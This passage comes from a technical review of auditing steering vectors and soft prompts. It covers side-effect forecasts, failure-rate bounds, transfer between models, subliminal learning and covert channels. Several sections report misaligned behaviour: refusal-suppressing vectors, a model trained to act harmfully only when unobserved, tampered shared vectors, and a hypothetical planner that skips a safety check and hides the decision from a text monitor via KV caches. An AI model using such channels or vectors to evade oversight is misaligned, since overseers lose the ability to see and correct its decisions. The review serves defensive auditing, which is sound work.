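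Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast that doesn't require steering the model at all. From ordinary answers, they train a linear probe $r_j$ that detects behaviour $j$ in the activations of a later layer. They also fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the layer where the vector $v_i$ will enter. The predicted side effect of vector $i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

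$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j\rangle$$

The forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time for the 10% of side effects it predicted to be strongest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. An auditor could use it to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests. The scores may also be unreliable, since human raters reproduced the scoring model's ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviours they checked.

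Some side effects directly affect safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models and found that suppressing refusals could lower scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Vectors meant to reduce false statements shifted the models' political views, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. These side effects appeared even though the researchers had, by default, discarded any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, which is close to the level at which Luo and colleagues matched their vectors. A small disturbance on neutral prompts therefore doesn't guarantee small side effects elsewhere.

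Written prompts can have side effects too, so steering should be compared with prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, measuring fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to attacks. No steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt without also doing more damage overall. Some of these methods beat prompting on AxBench, but that benchmark checks for far fewer side effects. For a given method, stronger steering generally did more damage.

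### Why a vector works on some inputs and fails on others

These figures are averages, and a vector's effect can vary from one input to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for the cause of this variation in the data used to build each vector. It tests Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Vectors tended to have larger effects and move fewer inputs the wrong way when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters along the vector. Too little data probably wasn't the main problem, since each vector used 250 pairs and about 150 were enough to give a stable vector for most of the question sets.

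These findings are a problem for SteerCheck. When the differences agree closely, $A$ is high and the sign-randomized vectors are close to the original or its opposite. The strictest comparison is therefore least informative for the vectors that should work most reliably. In later tests, including the one with French, Luo and colleagues reversed exactly half of the differences in each block of 16. They didn't measure how much of the original direction remained, but the reversal should cancel much of what the pairs share.

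Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best one is a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the vector by the spread of the activations within each group:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

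Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the activations for the wanted and unwanted answers. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's choices. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a measure of how well a concept lines up with the model's output vectors had higher correlations, from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. An auditor with the original pairs can calculate the signal-to-noise ratio in seconds, and a low value is a good reason to doubt a company's claims. A high value is weaker evidence that the claims are true, because Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers and the ratio doesn't measure side effects.

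Both predictions are about a concept as a whole, but a user cares about one conversation. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* argues that, under its assumptions, a vector's direction can't fully determine how well it will work on a particular input. Success may be easier to predict once the model has started to answer. The method in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) generates the first few tokens with the vector on, runs the same tokens again with it off, and uses the differences in activations to predict whether steering will succeed on that prompt.

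Steering vectors trained by gradient descent don't need hundreds of example pairs, and sometimes one example is enough. The post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tests this on an existing model trained to choose harmful actions only when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Each vector was trained on one prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the prompts where it normally behaved well, and subtracting it made the model behave well on 83.4% of the prompts where it normally chose the harmful action.

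Of 24 vectors, each trained on a single example to stop Gemma 2 2B from refusing harmful requests, the best succeeded on 96.9% of the test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. A developer therefore can't rely on a vector like this without testing it. The successes matter more to an auditor, because they show that a vector trained on one harmless-looking prompt can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere, so the auditor can't use the training data to narrow down where to look.

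### What a clean test result covers

Suppose a company tests a steered model $n$ times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

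The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The secure-code vector produced no harmful answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which gives an upper bound of $3/313$, or just under 1%. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about one harmful answer in every 105 such requests. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require 30,000 tests without a failure.

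The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of the inputs that matter, but users may send inputs quite different from those in a benchmark. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. The steered models kept their general abilities and still largely refused harmful requests, so they passed the tests that developers usually run. But when the researchers added *jailbreaks*, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, before the same harmful requests, the steered models complied much more often than the original ones, even with steering vectors built specifically to preserve refusals. More tests with plain harmful requests would have lowered the bound without revealing the problem.

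Changing the language can have a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, most methods still produced the target concept about as strongly. But 11 of 13 methods, including written prompts, reduced the relevance of the answers more than they did in English.

Even a random sample can miss rare inputs. In the earlier example, a soft prompt misfiles the one email in 200 that mentions a lawyer. A random sample of 300 emails has a 22% chance ($0.995^{300}$) of including no such email. The bound of 1% would still be correct, since the true error rate is 0.5%, but the model would misfile every email that mentions a lawyer.

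The bound also applies only to the strength that the auditor tested. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports a separate experiment in which the insecure-code vector was added to the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at five strengths. At strength 1, one of the 313 answers was harmful and coherent, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. At strength 2.5, 117 answers were, or 37%. Changing the strength creates a different intervention with its own failure rate. An auditor also can't assume that the highest strength is the worst case, as Hewitt's vector with four different tasks already suggested. At strength 5, no answers were both harmful and coherent, but only because all but 4 of the 313 were gibberish.

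## Whether interventions and their audits transfer between models

A test result for a vector applies only to the model and strength the auditor tested. But companies often retrain and replace their models, and a developer with a working soft prompt or steering vector will want to keep it. Most research on transfer is about whether the vector still has its effect in the new model. An auditor also needs to know whether the old findings about the vector still hold, which is a separate question.

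### Why a vector belongs to one model

Anyone can give a written prompt to a different model, which splits the text into its own tokens and looks up its own embeddings for them. The new model may follow the prompt less well, but people can still read the instruction. Even the odd request for "a lack answer" worked in a second model.

A vector's numbers have meaning only relative to the axes of one model's activation space, and training determines those axes partly by chance. Another model may encode the same concept along a different combination of axes, or have a different number of them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) did no better than chance when copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models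 have the same number of layers and equally wide residual streams.

Closely related models are an exception, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights and seems to leave much of the activation space unchanged. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve performance in mathematics and swapped them, without adjustment, between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same Qwen2.5 model. Most swaps kept a substantial part of the gain. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for ten traits in two variants of OLMo 3, but not for models from different families.

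### Fitting a map between two models

For less closely related models, the usual remedy is a linear map. A developer runs both models on the same ordinary texts, records their activations $h_A$ and $h_B$, and finds the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best satisfy

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

The texts need no labels and don't have to involve the behaviour that the vector controls.

Suppose two tiny models have activations of only two numbers. In model A, the first number rises with how formal a text is, and the second with how optimistic it is. Three harmless sentences give these activations:

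| Sentence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Formal | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Optimistic | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

One map fits them exactly:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Model B represents formality with its second number, at twice model A's scale, and optimism with its first number, with the sign reversed. The steering vector $(1, 0)$ makes model A more formal, but the same vector would make model B less optimistic. The map converts it to $M(1,0)^\top = (0, 2)^\top$, which makes model B more formal. The map's offset cancels because a steering vector is a difference between activations.

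Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that probes need a different rule from steering vectors. To use model A's probe $w$ on model B, one maps model B's activations back to model A's space with a reverse map $N$ and then applies $w$, which is equivalent to using $N^\top w$ as the probe on model B. In the example, the formality probe $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$. This points the same way as the transferred steering vector, but in real models the two directions can differ.

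Real maps also fit much worse. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts. On new neutral texts, the maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the second model's activations. On texts about truthfulness and sentiment, the concepts they wanted to transfer, the maps explained only 13% to 47%.

A poor fit can change what a vector does. Suppose the three sentences had not included an optimistic one. The data would then contain no information about the second column of $M$, and the usual method would leave that column at zero. Take the vector $(0.1, 1)$, which makes model A much more optimistic and slightly more formal. The incomplete map turns it into $(0, 0.2)$. Researchers usually rescale a transferred vector to a standard length, here 1, which gives $(0, 1)$. The transferred vector only increases formality, which was a slight side effect in model A.

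This example is extreme, but some real methods also discard directions. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the 256 directions along which each model's activations on benign texts vary most, fits the map between those, and rescales the result. Any part of a vector outside those directions is lost. This could remove a hidden effect that the auditor missed, or make a remaining one relatively stronger.

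The developer also has to decide which layers of the two models correspond. Many methods pair layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model is matched with the middle of the other. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to find the correspondence for 42 ordered pairs of seven models. Each layer of one model matched a band of neighbouring layers in the other, and the best mixture depended on the input. Restricting each layer to a single counterpart made the match worse. The learned maps beat fixed pairing by the most when the models came from different families, although pairs that included Gemma still did worse than others.

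To steer with this method, Sudakov and colleagues map an activation into the other model's space, apply the vector there, and map the resulting change back. The change therefore depends on the prompt, even if the original intervention was a single fixed vector. An auditor who had approved that vector would also have to examine the two maps.

### Soft prompts in another model

Early work found that soft prompts transfer poorly between models. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, considered direct copying infeasible and trained a small network to translate soft prompts from RoBERTa to the much larger T5. When the network was trained on laptop reviews, its translation of a prompt for restaurant reviews reached 85.7% accuracy, close to the 88.1% of a prompt trained on T5 itself. But its translation of a prompt for judging whether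 one sentence follows from another scored 32.4%, about the same as a random prompt.

*Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to translate soft prompts from one T5 model to another without task data. The researchers fitted maps between the two models' embeddings of 4,000 tokens and applied them to the prompts. In their best setting, the new model did better with 88.9% of the translated prompts than with no prompt. But even in their strongest settings, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower than with prompts trained for the new model. The translated prompts also no longer controlled the form of the answer. When the new model could write freely, it scored zero because its answers didn't match any allowed label, so the researchers had it rank the allowed labels instead. Prompts trained for longer on the old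 model transferred less reliably.

In a September 2026 experiment, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* took soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in images and loaded them unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. On 13 of 20 datasets, the newer model did better with the prompt than without it, by an average of 2.9 points out of 100. On the other seven it did worse, by an average of 3.1 points. Its average across all 20 datasets rose from 9.9 to 10.7, while Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 14.7 with the same prompts.

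The researchers also gave the newer model a written instruction derived from each soft prompt, and the copied vectors beat the instruction on 18 of 20 datasets. That advantage is probably real, because a fair coin would give at least 18 heads in 20 tosses only about once in 5,000 attempts. The copied vectors' 13 wins out of 20 against no prompt could easily be luck, since a fair coin would give at least 13 heads about 13% of the time. All these results come from single runs, and repeated training runs varied by 20% to 28%.

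This advantage is a problem for an auditor, because the vectors gave the newer model something useful that wasn't in the text describing them. An auditor who approved the text would have approved only part of what the company transferred.

### Steering vectors in another model

Within some model families, steering vectors transferred from one model to another work about as well as the second model's own. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter version. They converted the vectors using a map fitted on the output vectors that models use to score tokens, which requires the models to share a vocabulary. In most cases, the transferred vectors changed the larger model's answers to multiple-choice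 questions in much the same way as its own vectors did. The approach may not suit every family, since the token embeddings of the Gemma 2 models were much less alike.

Lee and colleagues also found that the transferred vectors had similar nearest tokens to the originals. For a vector that makes a model prefer immediate rewards, these tokens included "immediate" after the transfer. But they had fitted the map to match each token's output vector with its counterpart, so some of this agreement follows from the method. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the vector does the same thing in both models.

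Transfer between model families is less complete. Sadeghi and Becker moved vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. At strengths that caused the same KL divergence on neutral text, the transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

Bonás and colleagues found much larger differences when they moved vectors from smaller to larger models in the same family. Their vectors affect how often a model proposes harmful actions with software tools. Subtracting the transferred vector reduced these proposals by 7.7 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model and by 35.2 in Llama-3.1-70B. When different language models judged the answers, the reduction in Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points.

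When they added the vectors instead, with strengths chosen separately for each, the transferred vector had a far larger effect than the native one in Qwen and a far smaller effect in Llama. In Llama, a control vector computed from shuffled labels had a larger effect than the transferred one. A shuffled vector can overlap with the original, as Luo and colleagues' sign-randomized vectors did, but the result still makes it doubtful that the transferred vector worked through the intended concept.

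### Whether the audit transfers

None of these studies audited a vector in one model and then checked whether the findings held in another. The closest evidence concerns probes, which auditors could use to monitor a steered model. Sadeghi and Becker found that transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this was a larger share than transferred steering vectors kept of their effect. The evidence is weaker than it looks because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The native probes were also close to perfect, which raises the percentages for transferred probes.

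If the pattern holds, a company could move a truthfulness vector and a truthfulness probe to a new model and find that the probe works almost as well as before, but the vector has lost half its effect. An auditor could not infer that loss, or the vector's side effects, from the probe's accuracy.

Probes can also fail after a transfer without any obvious sign. Bakker and Louizos transfer probes without fitting a map between the models, by describing each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of texts, usually 300, instead of by its raw numbers. Any model can process the same texts, so a probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another. In each group of tasks, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of their above-chance performance.

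One of the failures was a probe that predicts whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred probe scored 52.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A probe trained on that model scored about 78.5, so the model encoded the information but the transferred probe didn't detect it. The transferred probe still gave every solution a score, so an auditor would have needed labeled examples from the new model to discover the failure, and the transfer was supposed to make those examples unnecessary.

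A description of a vector may likewise not hold in a new model. Suppose an auditor has established that a vector makes the old model disagree more with mistaken users and leaves everything else unchanged. If the vector also makes the new model disagree more with mistaken users, that is little evidence that it still leaves everything else unchanged. The new model may respond differently to the same change in its activations, and any map used to transfer the vector may have altered it.

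### What to repeat after a model update

Many updates change a model less than replacing it would, and some seem to leave its activations almost unchanged. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties on two small models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the same probes again. After compressing the weights to fewer bits, only 1.9% of the probes lost at least five points on the same scale from 50 to 100, and none became unusable. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% lost that much, depending on the method, and about one in seven became unusable. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes related to refusals were the least.

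Duan could repair the damaged probes without new labels by fitting a map from the updated model's activations back to the original model's, using the same unlabeled texts for both, and applying the old probe to the result. In a targeted test, all 111 probes that needed repair either recovered half of their lost performance or scored above 70. Some may still have been worse than before.

Developers could try the same approach for steering vectors, but Duan's results don't show that it would work. His repair only had to restore a score he could check against labels, and an auditor has no labels for side effects nobody has noticed yet.

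The evidence supports repeating most of an audit after any fine-tuning, and all of it after a change of model:

| Result from the old model | What to do with it after the update |
|---|---|
| Layer and strength | Choose them again, since the best values can differ between models |
| Description of the vector | Treat it as a hypothesis and test its predictions again |
| Size of the intended effect | Measure it again with the same prompts |
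| Side effects and upper bounds on failure rates | Run the full tests again, because the old results are not a sample of the new model's behaviour |
| Probes and other monitoring tools | Check them against labeled examples from the new model, and repair or retrain them if needed |

If a model has only been compressed, a smaller set of spot checks may be enough. This is less certain for steering vectors than for probes, since Duan tested only probes. Even if the model is replaced entirely, the auditor can reuse the test questions and scoring rules, because they are written in words.

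### From a small model to a larger one

Testing a vector on a small model costs much less than testing it on a large one, so a company may want to audit it on the small model and then apply it to the large one. Some results seem to support this. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for the correct answer to multiple-choice knowledge questions from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. It scored 94.8, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model. Lee and colleagues' vectors also worked in a larger Llama model. But the first result is about reading one property, and the second is about producing intended effects. Neither experiment tested whether a vector with no harmful side effects in the small model also has none in the large one.

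There is good reason to expect new side effects in a larger model, because it has more skills for an intervention to bring out. Petrov and colleagues found experimental evidence that a prefix mostly brings out skills a model already has, and the same may be true of steering vectors. If a vector makes a model more likely to try to deceive users, a small model may deceive too clumsily for the tests to count it, while a large one does it well. The small model would then pass because it lacked the ability, and no number of further tests on it would give a bound for the large model.

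Small models are still useful for finding problems. A harmful side effect in the small model is a good reason to look for the same effect in the large one, and auditors can reuse the prompts that revealed it. Finding no side effect in the small model is much weaker evidence about the large one. Testing only the small model would rarely be necessary. Bonás and colleagues had to run the larger model and record its activations to fit the map and choose the strength, and a company that can do this can also run the auditor's tests on the larger model.

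## Whether vectors can carry hidden effects or messages

A *covert channel* passes information or influence through something that the people monitoring a system don't expect to carry any. Vectors suit this well because nobody can read them and one vector can hold more than a thousand tokens of text. An overseer might encounter covert channels in three places. A steering vector labeled for one purpose can have a second effect. A model's trait can pass to another model through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. Models that work together can also send each other vectors where a monitor expects text.

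### A second effect in a shared vector

Some developers download steering vectors made by others. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in experiments on two open models that a shared steering artifact can pass ordinary checks of its origin and advertised effect while weakening the model's refusals. A geometric defence closed about 82% of the gap between tampered and clean vectors. They advise users to test a shared vector on harmful requests as well as on the kind of input it was made for.

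The defence covers only refusals, and protecting another behaviour would require knowing in advance which one. Hewitt's vectors switch to an unrelated task when used at another strength or in combination, which suggests that a second effect could be almost anything. People do share vectors, but this danger has been shown only in experiments, with vectors the researchers tampered with themselves.

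### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a trait by training on another model's output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers use a system prompt to tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on what remains. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

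*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, which Camila Blank, Arthur Conmy and three co-authors published in June 2026, explains this with steering vectors. On their account, the system prompt affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and the student learns nearly the same vector from the numbers. Write $h_0$ for the activations of the original model and $h_S$ for those of the student. With $x$ for a request to continue a sequence, $s_{\text{cat}}$ for the cat prompt and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ for a neutral one:

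$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_S(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_0(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$v_{\text{teacher}}$ is the average shift that the cat prompt causes, and $v_{\text{student}}$ is the average shift that training causes. The two grew more alike during training. When a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, its shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to $v_{\text{teacher}}$.

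The resemblance could still be a by-product, so the researchers added and removed each vector to see whether it causes the preference:

| Vector | Added to the original model | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| $v_{\text{teacher}}$, while the teacher writes numbers | Students acquire the preference, though the teacher had no cat prompt | Students hardly acquire the preference, though the teacher had the cat prompt |
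| $v_{\text{student}}$, while a model answers questions | The original model shows the preference without any training | The student loses more than half of the preference |

Numbers can carry a preference for cats because a steering vector changes what the model writes about animals and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. The filter removes every mention of animals but leaves the altered numbers. A student can imitate those numbers by learning the vector, which then affects its answers about animals too. In direct support of this, adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ at a single token position, without any cat prompt, improved the original model's predictions of the teacher's numbers, closing about 32% of the gap to a model that had the prompt.

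The effect on numbers is specific to one model, which would explain why the trait rarely passes to a different model. Students that were copies of the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, named the cat in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0%. When the researchers trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same numbers, the share never rose by more than 0.7 percentage points.

Some traits don't transfer even between copies of the same model. Of 16 animal preferences, those that transferred were mostly ones whose vector also changed the model's preferences when researchers added it directly. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no such effect, and the students didn't acquire those preferences. But students also learned random vectors, which have no recognisable meaning. A student can therefore learn a teacher's vector without changing in any way that a behavioural test would detect.

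Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything. Removing it from the Qwen student left part of the preference in place. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, and the results were less clear after ten passes through the data than after two.

The finding also matters for vectors that a company uses openly. The researchers replaced the system prompt with steering vectors for traits such as happiness or talking like a pirate, and the students learned those traits too. If a company trains its next model on the output of a steered one, the new model may absorb the vector into its weights, where nobody could switch it off.

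### How training affects the transfer

Researchers disagree about how easily this could happen in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, called it a fragile by-product of training with adapters. They found that transfer peaked when the adapter's *rank* (the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix) was intermediate. Transfer disappeared when they retrained all the weights.

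They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. At the best rank, a student trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt gave "wolf" in 50.4% of answers. Without the system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. An auditor could therefore miss the trait by testing the student with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

The peak at intermediate ranks seems to come from using the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, transfer fell steadily as rank increased. On the same 25,800 examples, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully retrained student 3%. Using more distinct examples also strengthened the transfer, as did penalties that keep the student's weights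 close to the original. The researchers suspect that such constraints favour simple solutions, which express the preference more strongly. Developers often use these constraints to prevent unintended changes, but the constraints may make such changes more likely.

Full retraining doesn't rule out transfer either. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used a trained steering vector to bias the teacher. The bias reached students in four model families, even when the researchers retrained all the students' weights. The researchers also transferred whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans". The students still rarely produced these statements, but assigned them a higher probability than before.

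Transfer between different models is less settled. Feng and colleagues found a weak effect, but they describe a variant, phantom transfer, that crosses between models more readily. In phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait. People and language models can often still find traces of the trait in the remaining answers, so this variant may be only partly covert.

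Subliminal learning is well established in experiments. Cloud and colleagues produced it in commercial OpenAI models by fine-tuning them through the company's public service. These studies don't document a deployed product picking up a trait this way by accident.

### What an auditor could find in the data

An auditor cannot find the teacher's bias by reading its number sequences, but one who has the same base model can train on them. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the model and trained a single steering vector to reproduce the sequences. This vector had a high cosine similarity to the one that had biased the teacher. They then added the trained vector to the model at increasing strengths, asked neutral questions such as "Who are you?", and gave the answers to GPT-4o, which could often describe the bias. For example, the steered model kept repeating that Barack Obama was the CEO of Apple.

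The method failed in early tests on data from a teacher with a system prompt. By contrast, SALVE, the text-based method described earlier, works better when the bias came from a prompt. An auditor who doesn't know how the teacher got its bias has reason to try both.

How much data the auditor needs depends on what the data contains. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared students trained only on the tokens the teacher had picked with students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A few hundred sequences with these probabilities were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly, while tens of thousands with only the picked tokens gave a clearly worse result.

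Their explanation uses the same kind of sensitivity matrix $F$ as SteerCheck, here measured on number sequences. If $\Delta_T$ is the teacher's vector, $\Delta_S$ the student's current one and $N$ the number of tokens, each training step moves the student in approximately the direction

$$F(\Delta_T - \Delta_S) - \xi, \qquad \text{Cov}(\xi) \approx \frac{F}{N}$$

The term $\xi$ is noise from the teacher sampling each token at random from its probabilities. Parts of the vector that barely affect the numbers have small values in $F$, so the student learns them last. By then, noise has also built up in those directions over the repeated steps. Training on more tokens reduces the noise, and training on the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled tokens removes it.

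If a supplier's model is steered with one fixed vector, an auditor would therefore learn more from the model's next-token probabilities than from a much larger sample of its text. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also found that the gradients on data from steered models correlate with the steering vector, and suggested using this correlation to audit data.

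### What an auditor could find in the student

If the training data is gone, the student's weights may still reveal the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) adapted the logit lens to read the changes in a model's weights instead of its activations. This "weight lens" identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, without using the training data or a trained interpreter. The 35 traits included animals, colours and household objects.

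It is harder to find out what attitude the student has learned. Students of cat-loving teachers named the cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, and students of cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude made much more difference for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. A tool that outputs "cat" or "crimson" therefore gives the auditor a subject to ask about, but the auditor still has to test how the student treats it.

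Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a method, STIFLE, for finding a trait that nobody has specified. It requires several datasets that the same teacher wrote for different tasks. The auditor fine-tunes the base model on each dataset separately and records the change in weights. The trait should contribute about equally to every change, while the skills that the tasks teach should vary. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average change and $S$ for the covariance matrix of the changes, the estimated direction of the trait is

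$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

Suppose four datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

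Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, with ten tasks that included writing code and summarizing news. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. This suppressed the preference without harming the model's performance on the tasks they measured. To find out what an unknown direction represents, they pushed the model far along it, and the model began to mention the animal even when asked about the capital of France.

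The formula returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. It can also miss a trait that is much stronger in some datasets than in others. Egan and colleagues consider this failure mostly harmless, because students wouldn't reliably inherit such a trait. That argument is weaker for a backdoor, which can do serious damage even if it rarely acts. They leave backdoors to future work. Comparing neurons with those of the original model has exposed backdoors in other fine-tuned models, and may also help find them in students.

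An auditor could also use the transfer to uncover hidden behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) proposes training a fresh student on a suspect model's output and questioning the student instead. The student might pick up a hidden behaviour, such as writing expected test answers into code, before it learns to conceal it.

### Models that exchange vectors instead of text

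When several models divide up a task, they normally send each other text. Since 2025, researchers have built systems in which they send internal states instead. Some pass on the residual stream, and others use the *KV cache*, the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), model B joins the cache it receives from model A to the cache of its own system prompt, at every layer:

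$$K = [K_B; K_A], \qquad V = [V_B; V_A]$$

Model B can then attend to A's work almost as if it had processed the text itself. The received cache enters the model in the same way as a learned prefix. But *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) points out that these messages depend on the example, unlike a learned prefix, which stays the same. An auditor therefore can't test one fixed set of vectors and approve it.

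Models with the same weights can join their caches directly. Otherwise, a trained network usually has to translate the cache. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that when the receiving model didn't have the sender's context, its translated caches beat text messages in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and Qwen3 model pairs. Developers may want that advantage, but as of October 2026 they don't seem to be using cache sharing in products. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) states that cooperating agents exchange only text in every deployed system.

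Experiments therefore show that models can communicate usefully through vectors. The claim that models would use this to hide something from a monitor is supported only by argument. If they did, a monitor that reads text could miss decisions that models pass to each other. For example, a planning model might decide to skip a required safety check and pass its plan to a coding model as a cache. The monitor would see the finished code but not the decision, and might assume the check was left out by mistake.

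One possible defence for the simplest systems is to recompute the cache. The text and the model fully determine a cache computed from text, so if the sender has to log its text, an auditor with the same model can recompute the cache and compare the two. A difference larger than rounding error would mean that something else had entered the cache. This check fails if the sender reasons by feeding its own hidden states back in as inputs, because no text then corresponds to the result. The auditor would have to rely on interpretability tools, with the errors described earlier.

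Two recent methods address other parts of the problem. *KVMARK* (2026) adds a fragile watermark to a cache, which breaks if somebody alters the cache on its way to the receiver. The watermark protects an honest message from tampering but can't show whether the sender's message was honest. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains the sender's messages so that text can be reconstructed from them, and tests whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which cache it gets. An auditor could run a similar test by swapping in a cache from another task. If the receiver's answers change, the original cache was carrying something the receiver used. The reconstructed text would help a monitor, though it could be as incomplete as other descriptions of vectors.

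## Where vector interventions are used and what is disclosed

Outside research, vector interventions are easiest to find in software for open models, whose users often publish the vectors they make. When a company adds a vector to a model on its own servers, outsiders have no published vector to find, so they depend mostly on what the company reports.

### Control vectors in open software

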